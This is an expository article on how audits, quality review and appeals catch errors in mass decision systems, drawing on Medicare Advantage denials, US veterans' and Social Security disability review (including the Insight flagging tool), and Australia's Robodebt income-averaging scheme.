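# Automating quality checks and appeals in decision systems

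## How quality checks and appeals find errors

Large organisations decide millions of cases. Health insurers decide whether to pay for a scan, welfare agencies whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, social media companies whether a post stays up, and hospitals whether a mammogram needs a closer look. To catch mistakes, organisations have long had staff recheck a sample of cases and let the people affected ask for a second decision. They are now giving parts of both jobs to software. It matters which mistakes the software can catch, because a misread rule harms everyone it applies to until somebody notices, while a slip in one person's file harms only that person.

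A decision pipeline is a series of human or automated stages that leads to a decision on a case, with each stage using the output of the one before. When a doctor asks an insurer to cover an operation, for instance, her office sends in the records, a clerk or a program compares them with the insurer's criteria, and a nurse or physician approves or refuses the request. A mistake at one stage can pass to later ones (error propagation), where it may grow, stay the same or be corrected.

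The checker is the person, fixed software rule, or AI model that reviews a decision already made or drafted. When software drafts the decision and a person approves it, the person is the checker and the approval is a human sign-off. People in this role tend to accept the software's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias.

Quality assurance is review that the organisation starts, usually on a sample of cases, to measure or correct errors. An appeal is review that the affected person starts. American administrative lawyers have argued about the balance between the two since at least 1973, when the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to adopt statistical quality assurance. Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray, whose research led the Conference to renew that advice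 in 2021, argue for it in *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, published in The Regulatory Review. They worry that an agency can make errors on a large scale while appeals correct them only one claimant at a time, so that many errors never come to light.

Two refused payments from an audit of Medicare Advantage show the difference between random and systematic errors. Medicare Advantage is the set of private plans that now cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and disabled people. One insurer refused to pay $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because, it said, nobody had authorised it in advance. The authorisation was in the file, but the insurer's reviewer had missed it. This was a random error, a mistake in one case that doesn't share a cause with mistakes in others. Another insurer had told its staff to pick the right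 taxpayer number by hand whenever a provider had several, but a programming error stopped the claims system from sending them those claims. The system picked a number itself, which made a provider in the insurer's network appear to be outside it, and the insurer refused a $108 claim for physical therapy. The insurer later admitted that the same fault may have affected 163 other claims. This was a systematic error, in which one fault produces the same mistake in every case of a certain kind.

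*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations on government AI, lists several sources of error in automated systems: inaccurate or biased training data, program logic that does not match the law, wrong data about an individual, a person's misreading of an unclear machine recommendation, and the errors a probabilistic tool sometimes makes even when everyone has done their job. Bad training data and bad program logic are the obvious sources of systematic error, but an unclear recommendation can also cause it if every reader misreads it in the same way.

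### What each check can see

Quality reviewers choose which cases to check. They can draw cases at random, take a set number from each group, target cases with a particular feature, or review every case. In a random audit, auditors closely review cases drawn at random from all decisions, including those that nobody has questioned. Because every decision has a known chance of selection, auditors can use the error rate in the sample to estimate the rate in the whole caseload. A targeted review usually finds more errors per hour of work, but reviewers can't estimate the overall error rate from its findings.

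Software makes it easier to check every decision. According to The Regulatory Review essay, the US Social Security Administration has a tool that flags more than 30 types of possible error in draft decisions before they go out. An agency could run such a tool on every draft, but it would flag only the types of error its designers thought to include.

Appealed decisions are a self-selected sample, because someone has to learn of the decision, know that an appeal is possible, and think it worth the trouble. Landau and colleagues point out that many people cannot pay a lawyer, that free legal services are short of capacity, and that contesting a decision takes paperwork and hours away from work or caring for relatives. Nobody appeals a decision that went wrongly in their favour, so appeals don't reveal benefits paid in error or unnecessary operations. Landau and colleagues still consider appeals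 a valuable way to discover systemic errors, and they advise agencies to monitor the volume and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. That seems right, but a low rate could mean either that the decisions are good or that the people affected have given up.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed sum per member, which may give them a motive to refuse care. For many expensive services, they require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's approval before treatment. The government collects figures on the outcomes of these requests, and they illustrate well what appeals miss.

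In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and refused 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent) in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals. The insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed refusals, a share known as the overturn rate.

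Of 4.1 million denials, people appealed about 470,000 and won about 380,000, which is four in five appeals and 9 percent of all denials. The overturn rate covers only appealed cases, so it can't show what share of all denials were wrong. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, that share could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all of the roughly 3.6 million uncontested denials were sound, to 98 percent, if none were.

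Appealed denials are unlikely to be typical of all denials. People appeal when they expect to win, or when their doctor's office employs staff to file appeals. Appeal rates also vary by insurer. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6 percent of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9 percent. Overturn rates ranged from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene.

A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong given the information the insurer had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Half of Denials Get Reversed* reports that an executive at one Illinois medical group told Bloomberg that about 60 percent of the appeals her practice won stemmed from administrative problems such as missing records. That is one practice's estimate, relayed by a newsletter hostile to insurers, but it gives some idea of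 how large the effect might be. An upheld denial may still be wrong if the person who hears the appeal uses the same criteria as the person who issued the denial.

The appeal procedure can also affect the overturn rate. Under a new federal disclosure rule, insurers published separate 2025 figures for standard (non-urgent) requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports overturn rates for these requests of 67 percent among the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, 47 percent in Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an outside reviewer, which does not happen in the other two markets. This may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to review first appeals more carefully,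 which would raise their overturn rate even if their original decisions were no different. The 67 percent rate does not show a fall from 80.7 percent in 2024, because it covers fewer insurers and only standard requests. The rule also does not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports zero percent overturned may have rejected every appeal or received none.

Services with lower denial rates can have higher overturn rates. Government inspectors published two reports in June 2026 on care after a hospital stay. According to KFF's summary, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, insurers had refused 65 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 12 percent for skilled nursing facilities. On appeal, they reversed 36 percent of the long-term hospital refusals and 43 percent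 of the rehabilitation refusals (MedCity News, 2026), but 95 percent of the skilled nursing refusals, as reported in the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The inspectors inferred from the 95 percent overturn rate that insurers had at first refused some patients medically necessary care. They also said the rate raised concerns about denials that nobody had appealed, though appeal data can't show how many of those were wrong.

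### Sampling the denials directly

To learn how many denials are wrong, someone has to check a sample that includes denials nobody complained about. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the audit that produced the radiation and physical therapy cases above. The inspectors asked 15 of the largest insurers for a list of every denial they had issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. They drew a stratified random sample of 250 denied prior authorisations and 250 denied payments, then dropped the cases that did not fit the study, which left 247 and 183. Experts in medical billing compared each denial with Medicare's coverage rules, and a physician read the records when the answer depended on medical need.

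An estimated 13.3 percent of the refused authorisations had met Medicare's rules (95 percent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3), which is about 1,631 people in one week. Wrong denials that were corrected within three months made up only 2.8 percent of all refusals (interval 1.4 to 5.7), or about 343. Roughly four in five of the wrong denials had not been corrected by then.

In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial of authorisation that somebody appealed. The other wrong denials stood because nobody appealed them.

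The audit allows a rough check on the appeal figures. By the inspectors' earlier count, insurers overturned about 75 percent of appealed denials in 2014–2016. Treating that overturn rate as an error rate would overstate the problem more than fivefold. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million refused authorisations on appeal, just under 6 percent. Counting only those reversals as errors would miss more than half of the errors. These comparisons are loose because the years do not match, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much.

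The 13.3 percent estimate is uncertain because it depends on the files that insurers handed over and on reviewers' clinical judgement. One physician could confirm that a denial was right, but three had to agree that the treatment had been medically necessary, which probably lowered the estimate. The standard is also disputed. Many of the refusals followed insurers' own clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an x-ray before a CT scan. Guidance from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, was so vague that the inspectors could not tell whether CMS would consider some of these denials improper. The sample also included only denials, so the estimate does not cover treatment that insurers wrongly approved.

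Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for automated review. In *Health Affairs* in January 2026, Stanford researchers reported finding no study that compared denials, or wrongful denials, with and without AI, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*. They define a wrongful denial as one reversed on appeal. A study using that definition would still leave out uncontested cases, which accounted for most of the errors in the 2019 sample.

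### When the checker shares the mistake

An error can go unnoticed because the decision is never checked, as in the cases so far, but a check can also pass a wrong decision.

If a checker reviews 100,000 decisions, of which 5,000 are wrong, and catches 80 percent of the errors, 1,000 errors remain. The miss rate, the share of wrong decisions that the checker passes as right, is 20 percent. But if 2,000 of the 5,000 errors come from one misread rule, and the checker misreads the rule the same way, all 2,000 go through. The checker still catches 80 percent of the other 3,000, which is 2,400, and misses 600. In total, 2,600 wrong decisions remain, and the true catch rate is 2,400 out of 5,000, or 48 percent.

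One way to measure a checker is a planted-error test, in which testers insert known mistakes into cases and count how many the checker finds. If they plant only the kinds of mistake they can think of, the checker can find 80 percent of them and still miss every rule error, and the organisation could easily go on believing the 80 percent figure. A safer measure is an independent outcome, a later fact that shows whether a decision was right without relying on the decider or the checker, such as a cancer that appears some months after a clear mammogram. However, many decisions never produce an independent outcome.

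Errors are correlated when decider and checker make them on the same cases more often than chance would give. Let e₁ be the share of cases that the decider gets wrong and e₂ the share that the checker would get wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on a share e₁·e₂ of cases. Write each party's result on a case as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The correlation ρ between the two is then the amount by which the joint error rate exceeds e₁·e₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(e₁(1−e₁)) and √(e₂(1−e₂)). Rearranging gives:

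joint error rate = e₁·e₂ + ρ·√(e₁(1−e₁)·e₂(1−e₂))

If the decider and the checker each have an error rate of 10 percent and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong on 1 percent of cases, so the checker misses one in ten of the decider's mistakes. If ρ is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 percent of cases, and the checker misses more than half of the decider's mistakes even though its own accuracy is the same.

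A checker whose errors are less correlated with the decider's can be more useful than a more accurate one. Starting from ρ = 0.5, halving the checker's error rate to 5 percent lowers the joint error rate to 3.8 percent, while halving the correlation instead lowers it to about 3.3 percent. When the two error rates differ, ρ cannot reach 1, so a moderate value may already be the maximum. If the decider errs on 5 percent of cases and the checker on 20 percent, ρ cannot exceed about 0.46, and at that value the checker catches none of the decider's errors.

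A decider and a checker can make correlated errors because they share a manual, a training course, a piece of software or a gap in the file. In one case from the 2022 audit, an insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The insurer's criteria allowed only one such device in that time, but Medicare has no such limit. A second reviewer carefully applying the same criteria would have refused the walker again. Experimenters can directly measure how much two AI models' errors overlap by giving both models the same questions with known answers. In a pipeline of many stages, a shared mistake has more chances to compound.

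### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose that a fault is present in a share p of all decisions, and that an auditor who meets an affected case has a chance r of recognising it. Each case drawn at random then has a chance p·r of exposing the fault. The chance that at least one of n cases does so is:

1 − (1 − p·r)ⁿ

With p at 2 percent, the results look like this:

| Chance that the auditor recognises the fault (r) | Chance that 150 cases reveal it | Cases needed for a 95 percent chance |
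|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1 | 26% | about 1,500 |
| 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

The first row shows that a modest random audit will very probably include at least one case of a fault that affects one decision in fifty, whether the organisation decides ten thousand cases a year or ten million. Rarer faults are harder to find. If all 164 claims affected by the taxpayer-number fault had fallen in the week that the inspectors sampled, they would have made up about 0.1 percent of the refused payments, and a simple random sample of 183 would have had about a one in six chance of including one. The inspectors' sample did include one, which suggests that they probably missed other faults of the same sort.

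The formula overstates the chance of finding a fault in the middle rows because it assumes that recognizing an error in one case is independent of recognizing it in another. In practice, an auditor who misunderstands a rule misunderstands it on every file. If there is an even chance that the audit team knows the rule at all, a sample of 150 cases will reveal the fault about 48 percent of the time, not 78 percent, and a larger sample can never raise the figure above 50 percent.

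The bottom row shows what happens when an auditor misreads the rules in the same way as the original decision-maker. The inspectors found the walker and x-ray cases because they checked the denials against Medicare's rules. An auditor who used the insurer's criteria would have marked those denials correct, no matter how many were in the sample. An automated auditor has the same problem. Software can increase n to the whole caseload at little cost, but that doesn't change r.

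### Faults that nobody recognises and faults that nobody fixes

A check can fail because the checker does not recognise the fault, or because somebody corrects the case but nobody changes the rule. One insurer in the 2022 audit refused an MRI to a 69-year-old whose hand still hurt five months after a fall, because its criteria required an x-ray first. The insurer reversed the refusal on appeal, but such a reversal helps later patients only if someone reports it to the people who write the criteria.

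Acting on the errors that checks and appeals find can take years. In 2018 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that CMS address the persistent problems found in its own audits of insurers and monitor appeal outcomes more closely. CMS had not carried out the recommendations by March 2022, but it then agreed to issue guidance on insurers' private criteria. A federal rule that took effect in June 2023 bars Medicare Advantage insurers from applying prior authorisation more restrictively than traditional Medicare would, starting with cover for 2024. In 2024 the insurers denied 7.7 percent of requests, up from 6.4 percent in 2023, and the overturn rate stayed above 80 percent, as it had every year since 2019. These figures don't show whether wrong denials became rarer, which would require reviewing the files for another random sample of denials.

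## Quality review of veterans' and Social Security disability decisions

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals checked random samples of its own decisions for more than 15 years, so its records are unusually good evidence of how well human quality review worked before software was involved. The Board hears appeals from veterans who dispute a ruling by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) on disability compensation or other benefits. A veteran can appeal the Board's decision to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which can uphold, change, or reverse the decision, or remand it (send it back for the Board to decide again).

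### A natural experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board picked 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft opinions at random and gave them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted the programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands.

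Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection of drafts for review as an experiment. Because chance alone determined which drafts the attorneys read, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other respect, so any later difference in outcomes would be the effect of the review. Using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, they found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. The large number of cases made the estimates precise, so the null result does not simply reflect too small a sample.

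Comparing reviewed with unreviewed decisions would miss a benefit that both share. Judges who know that reviewers may read any draft might take more care over all of them, which would improve both groups equally. But the programme was also supposed to fix the drafts that the attorneys read, and it seems to have done very little to improve those.

Ho and colleagues concluded from the Board's internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. The Board also used the reviews to calculate an accuracy rate. Every error an attorney recorded lowered that rate, so correcting errors conflicted with meeting the accuracy target. David Ames, a co-author and former chief of the quality review office, said it was wasting talented attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019).

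A lenient standard limits how many remands quality review can prevent. In an opinion piece, SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the researchers pointed out that the Board reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018, a year in which its output rose from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. If reviewers pass 94 of every 100 drafts, those 94 go out as they would have without review, and judges receive a memorandum about the other six. Even if the judges fix all six, and the court would otherwise have remanded every one of them, the review prevents only six remands per 100 decisions.

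Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for the Administrative Conference, warn that pressure for a high accuracy figure can make reviewers more lenient without their intending it. An agency may tell reviewers to record whatever an appeal court would object to, while in practice they let much more through. At one agency the standard weakened without anybody formally changing it. The report suggests comparing how often the court sends back decisions that reviewers found error-free with how often it sends back unreviewed decisions. If the rates are the same, the reviewers are probably looking for the wrong things.

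### Errors that the Board leaves uncounted

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the Board's reviews for fiscal years 2019 to 2022. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) presented the findings to a House subcommittee. Each month, attorneys compared about 300 randomly chosen drafts with checklists. Out of respect for the judges' discretion, they looked only for errors the Board calls "undebatable". A majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could send a judge a memorandum. The judge could then correct the draft, ask for reconsideration, or do nothing. The Board didn't track what the judges did, so it couldn't tell whether its reviews corrected any errors.

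In fiscal 2022 the attorneys found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they checked under the appeals procedure that took effect in 2019, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Curda estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under this procedure contained an error of the kind the Board counts, though judges may have corrected some before the veterans saw them. GAO's auditors could not verify the accuracy rate for two of the four years because the Board had lost the original data.

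Over roughly the same period, the court remanded about 80 percent of the Board decisions that veterans appealed. This is compatible with the accuracy rate because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and the court applies a different test. About three quarters of the recorded reasons for remand were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings or conclusions. Board officials objected that no statute defines an adequate explanation, and that many remands result from mediation without a judge examining the case. These objections are reasonable, and the Board also reports that remands rarely end in a reversal. But court officials told GAO that when the two sides agree to a remand, VA is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error, or a need for more information. Whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable, so attorneys who record only undebatable errors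 will pass most of the decisions that the court remands for inadequate explanation.

Reviewers found what looks like a systematic error. From fiscal 2020 to 2022, 31 percent of the errors recorded under the new procedure were improper remands, in which a Board judge sent a case back to VA's benefits office for unnecessary work. Officials suspected that judges were applying the old procedure's remand rules to new cases because they thought this would help the veteran. If so, judges' misunderstanding of one rule caused the most common error, and reviewers caught it in a random sample because they knew the new rule. The Board had not formally studied the cause, but in 2023 it and the benefits office set up a team to do so. Another frequent error, deciding an issue outside the Board's jurisdiction, fell from about 20 percent of errors to 4 percent in 2022, and officials did not know why.

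Analysing appeals together can also expose a misread rule. In 2017 the Board of Veterans' Appeals studied court remands in cases about extra-schedular ratings, disability ratings outside VA's standard schedule. Decisions that cited one precedent had very high remand rates, and the Board trained its judges to handle that precedent differently.

GAO made four recommendations, including that the Board study the causes of common errors and remands. The Board disagreed with a recommendation to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. GAO's *Board of Veterans Appeals* web page lists all four recommendations as open.

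### How Social Security prepared for automated review

The Social Security Administration runs a much larger disability appeals system. Roughly 1,500 administrative law judges hear cases from people whose claims it has refused, and the Appeals Council reviews the judges' decisions. By the end of fiscal 2016, 1.1 million people were waiting for a hearing and the average case took 543 days, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

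The agency also had human quality reviewers. From fiscal 2011, Appeals Council staff checked a random sample of favourable decisions before any money went out, but the sample covered only 1.6 percent of favourable decisions in fiscal 2014 and 2015. Regional staff also checked drafts. In February 2017, the agency told its inspector general that it had temporarily suspended those checks because of other critical work, according to a passage quoted by the blog Social Security News (2020), apparently from an inspector general's report.

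According to Ho, Marcus and Ray, the Social Security Administration had learned by the early 2000s that sending cases back to judges had little effect on how they worked, and that the reasons for these remands hardly changed over time. The Appeals Council therefore began to record errors in a form that staff could count. It mapped the issues that a judge must consider in about 2,000 types of decision and listed 156 errors, each with a code, so that different analysts would describe the same mistake in the same way. Staff could then see which errors were common in each hearing office.

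Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Judges had developed shortcuts through the rules that usually led to an acceptable decision but occasionally did not. Such a shortcut is a small-scale systematic error, because the judge takes it whenever the same situation comes up. Thirty remands with the same code from the same judge suggest a habit that would look like a slip in any single remand. The chapter is an insider's account, as Kurt Glaze created the software described next and his co-author Gerald Ray had been deputy executive director of the office that developed it.

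### What Insight reads and flags

A Social Security decision follows a fixed order, which makes it easier for software to read. The judge must settle up to five questions:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work?
2. Is the impairment severe and expected to last long enough?
3. Is it as serious as one of the roughly 200 conditions on the agency's list?
4. If not, can the claimant still do a previous job?
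5. If not, can the claimant do any other job that exists in significant numbers?

For the last two questions, the judge must also describe the claimant's residual functional capacity, which is the most the person can do despite their limitations. Staff write the decision in a template that prompts for each finding in turn.

Glaze, a Social Security attorney, proposed a tool called Insight to the Appeals Council's office in 2015. When staff run it on a decision, Insight extracts the findings and the reasons for them from the text, then retrieves facts about the claimant, such as date of birth and claim history, from the agency's case system. It applies fixed rules and machine-learning models to this information and flags possible errors of about 30 kinds, with links to the relevant policy. It doesn't recommend a remedy, and an on-screen notice reminds staff to treat each flag only as a starting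 point for their own analysis.

Some flags require only a lookup, as when a decision cites a regulation that does not exist. Others require a comparison with the case data. If a decision cites a rule for claimants of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth to see whether the rule applies. More complex flags compare one part of the decision with another, as when a judge finds that the claimant can do a particular job but also finds a limitation that rules it out.

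In hearing offices, the people who draft decisions for judges see Insight's flags before a decision goes out and can still change the text. At the Appeals Council, analysts see the flags while reviewing a decision that a judge has already issued, then advise the council whether to let it stand or send it back. Insight became available to all Appeals Council staff as an optional tool in August 2017. Hearing offices received it in stages from September 2017. A year later, the agency required all decision writers to run it on fully favourable decisions, which claimants have no reason to appeal, and planned to add unfavourable ones.

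### Errors of form and errors of judgment

Insight does not read the medical records behind a decision. It can catch errors visible in the decision's text, such as a missing finding, a wrong citation or a contradiction. But if the decision is internally consistent, Insight can't detect that the judge overlooked a specialist's report or gave too little weight to a claimant's pain.

Ho, Marcus and Ray cite two judges in the same hearing office, with the same population of claimants, one of whom granted 89 percent of claims and the other 19 percent. Some variation is unavoidable when people weigh evidence, but it is hard to believe that both judges were right. Yet either could have written decisions that were complete, correctly cited and free of contradictions.

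A contradiction in a draft decision can be a symptom of bad judgment, but flagging it doesn't show which half is wrong. Suppose a draft finds that a claimant can't stand for long but could work as a cashier who stands all day. The writer can ask the judge to reconsider the job, or can soften the sentence about standing. Either change removes the flag, though only one may be right.

Insight's designers also had to judge what counted as a breach of policy. Experts at the Appeals Council's office compiled the flags. When the SSA Office of the Inspector General audited the tool, the department responsible for disability policy had not yet checked whether the flags matched that policy. A flag based on a misreading would mislead every decision writer in the country in the same way. If the writers followed it, their decisions would appear to comply better with policy while getting worse.

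Ho, Marcus and Ray think that software could do much more if it also read the claims file. It could search a long file for records relevant to a disputed point, or show the adjudicator factually similar cases. This could help catch some errors of judgment, such as a finding that ignores a relevant test result, though a person would still have to decide how much weight the result deserved.

### Evidence on Insight's effects

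The Appeals Council's office compared analysts who used Insight with those who did not, in a study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months after its general release. Users recorded 0.9 errors per case and non-users 0.7. Users processed cases 4.7 days faster on average. The officials who decide cases on the analysts' advice returned 12.6 percent of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 percent of non-users' cases.

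Those differences are large, but analysts chose when to use the tool, and used it 55 to 60 percent of the time. More conscientious analysts, who would have done better anyway, may have used it more often, or analysts may have skipped it on awkward cases. The Board of Veterans' Appeals study doesn't have this problem, because its cases were selected at random. It is also unclear how many of the additional errors recorded by the tool's users were real.

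A second internal study found that two of the flags were correct more than 86 percent of the time they were raised. This measure, called precision, does not count the errors a tool misses, so a tool that raised only one flag a year would have a precision of 100 percent if that flag was correct. The inspector general's report gives no miss rate for Insight, but one employee surveyed by the auditors had found a few legal errors in a decision where the software had flagged none.

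Of the 274 users who answered the survey, 219 considered the flags accurate and 203 found them useful. Views on speed differed by office. At the Appeals Council, 75 of 204 users said Insight made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. In hearing offices, only 7 of 70 said it made them faster and 16 said it made them slower. One user explained that most of the feedback came after a draft was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision. Fewer than half of the employees who received the survey replied.

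The agency had expected Insight to improve drafts in hearing offices and so reduce remands, but whether the tool did so is not known. The agency introduced it in stages, starting at five sites, and could have compared offices with and without it. Instead, the agency mainly counted how often staff ran Insight (6,636 times between April and August 2018) and which flags came up. The inspector general could not determine from this whether decisions had improved or remands had fallen. In February 2019 the agency replied that many factors affect remands and that Insight could not guarantee a reduction, but it agreed to develop measures of the tool's performance and to have the policy department review the flags. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues wrote that internal studies associated Insight with better and faster work, but acknowledged that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and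 remands had been limited.

Even a fall in remands would be hard to interpret, because the Appeals Council's analysts use the same software, Insight, as the decision writers. A draft that the writer has cleared of flags will usually show none when the analyst runs it through Insight. If analysts rely on the flags, remands could fall simply because writers and analysts are now looking for the same 30 or so errors and missing the same others. An independent measure would need reviewers who read the full file and don't see the flags.

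### Grouping similar cases

The Appeals Council's office also tried to help reviewers by changing the order of their work. Data scientists trained an algorithm on coded information about pending cases and used it to sort them into small batches of similar cases. The agency believed the law did not allow it to set up specialised units for particular types of case, so the same employees handled the same cases in a different order. An analyst with several similar cases in a row could look up the relevant rules once and apply them to the whole batch. According to Glaze and colleagues, the project ran for a limited time and appeared to reduce processing time and the need to redo faulty work, though they give no figures.

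Batching might also help analysts notice systematic errors. An analyst who reads eight decisions on the same issue in one morning is more likely to notice a mistake they share than one who reads them over several months. But an analyst who misunderstands the rule may misapply it to the whole batch.

In a related project, the office used a simple statistical model to estimate which pending claimants were likely to win benefits, so that staff could handle those cases first. The model picked out about 10 percent of cases, although the average rate of fully favourable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent. Its designers had hidden the predictions from the people who decided the cases, so the overestimate affected a claimant's place in the queue but gave nobody a reason to approve a weak claim.

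### The Administrative Conference's advice

In Recommendation 2021-10, the Administrative Conference renewed its advice on quality assurance and, according to Glaze and colleagues, also recommended using data analytics and machine learning. Ho, Marcus and Ray, who wrote their draft report as consultants and did not speak for the Conference, advise agencies to collect good data on their cases before adopting AI and to employ people who understand both the law and the technology. They also say agencies should keep testing and revising a tool after introducing it, and should leave the final judgment to human adjudicators.

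Most of the report concerns quality assurance by people, but much of its advice applies equally to software. Agencies should add extra cases to their random samples where they suspect a particular problem. They should check whether different reviewers reach the same verdict on the same decision, and publish case data with the names removed so that outsiders can test a claim of 95 percent accuracy. An agency that wants a high accuracy rate can get one even more easily from software than from staff attorneys, because it can switch off the flags that come up most often.

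The advice to leave the final judgment to adjudicators assumes that they will notice when the software is wrong or has missed something. None of the figures on Insight measure this. An agency could test it by doing deliberately what the Board of Veterans' Appeals did by accident, showing the flags on a random half of its drafts and withholding them on the rest. Experienced lawyers could then review a sample from each half against the full file, without knowing which half a case came from.

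## Robodebt and Michigan's automated fraud findings

At the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Social Security Administration, a judge decided every case. In the 2010s, two benefit agencies used software to accuse people of owing money before any employee had looked at the file. One was Australia's Department of Human Services, whose debt recovery scheme became known as Robodebt. The other was Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which used a system called MiDAS to find and penalise fraud. Both agencies at times assumed that people earned their wages evenly over time, and both could treat a person's failure to respond as proof against them.

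### How income averaging creates a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients with casual or part-time jobs report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office has earnings figures from employers, but these cover a whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, Robodebt spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than the amount a person had reported for a fortnight, the department asked them for evidence that they had not under-reported. If they didn't provide it, the department demanded money back. Justice Kyrou, in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), a lecture on tribunal reform, adds that the department assumed the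 overpayment was the recipient's fault and charged a "recovery fee" of 10 percent.

Suppose a student works for half the year, earning $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights, or $20,800 in total, and claims no benefit in that time. For the other 13 fortnights she studies, earns nothing, truthfully reports zero and receives $500 a fortnight in benefit. To keep the example simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 a fortnight. The software divides $20,800 by 26 to get $800 a fortnight. Earning that much would reduce her benefit by half of $600, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $300 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. Although she owes nothing, she is given a debt of $3,900, which the fee raises to $4,290.

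The method would give an accurate result for a clerk who actually earned $800 every fortnight. It went wrong when earnings were uneven, so its errors were systematic and fell mainly on students, casual workers and people who moved between work and benefits.

Staff seldom used income averaging before Robodebt. When they did, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent of them differed. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, but at that rate an auditor who recalculated two randomly chosen debts by hand would have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least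 one that differed.

### The checks that Australia dropped

The department had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt. According to Kyrou, compliance officers reviewed the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, and often asked both the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, officers stopped doing this, and recipients had to disprove the income figure they received.

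Robodebt's official purpose was to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. The compliance branch was also under pressure to handle more cases, and the government wanted savings from the welfare budget. A departmental minute of June 2014 proposed using averaging more widely and suggested promoting the change as a way to spare third parties paperwork. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy and the law, advised that year that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The March 2015 proposal to a cabinet committee did not explicitly mention averaging and stated that the method of calculating overpayments would not change.

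The first version of the scheme began on 1 July 2015 and still used staff to process cases, though it greatly increased the use of averaging. The online version went live on 11 July 2016 and handled most cases without department staff. The scheme covered benefits paid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so a person might have to find payslips from a job they had left six years earlier.

In 2015, officials ran a pilot with 2,600 recipients. About 60 percent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. The head of the department did not receive a written brief on the results. The low response rate should have been a warning, because the department would calculate debts by averaging when people did not respond.

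Employees noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her supervisor in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. A year later she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

By then the press was also criticising the scheme. The department answered that about 80 percent of the initial letters it had sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics inferred from this a 20 percent error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a debt calculated by averaging counted towards the 80 percent whether or not the person owed it.

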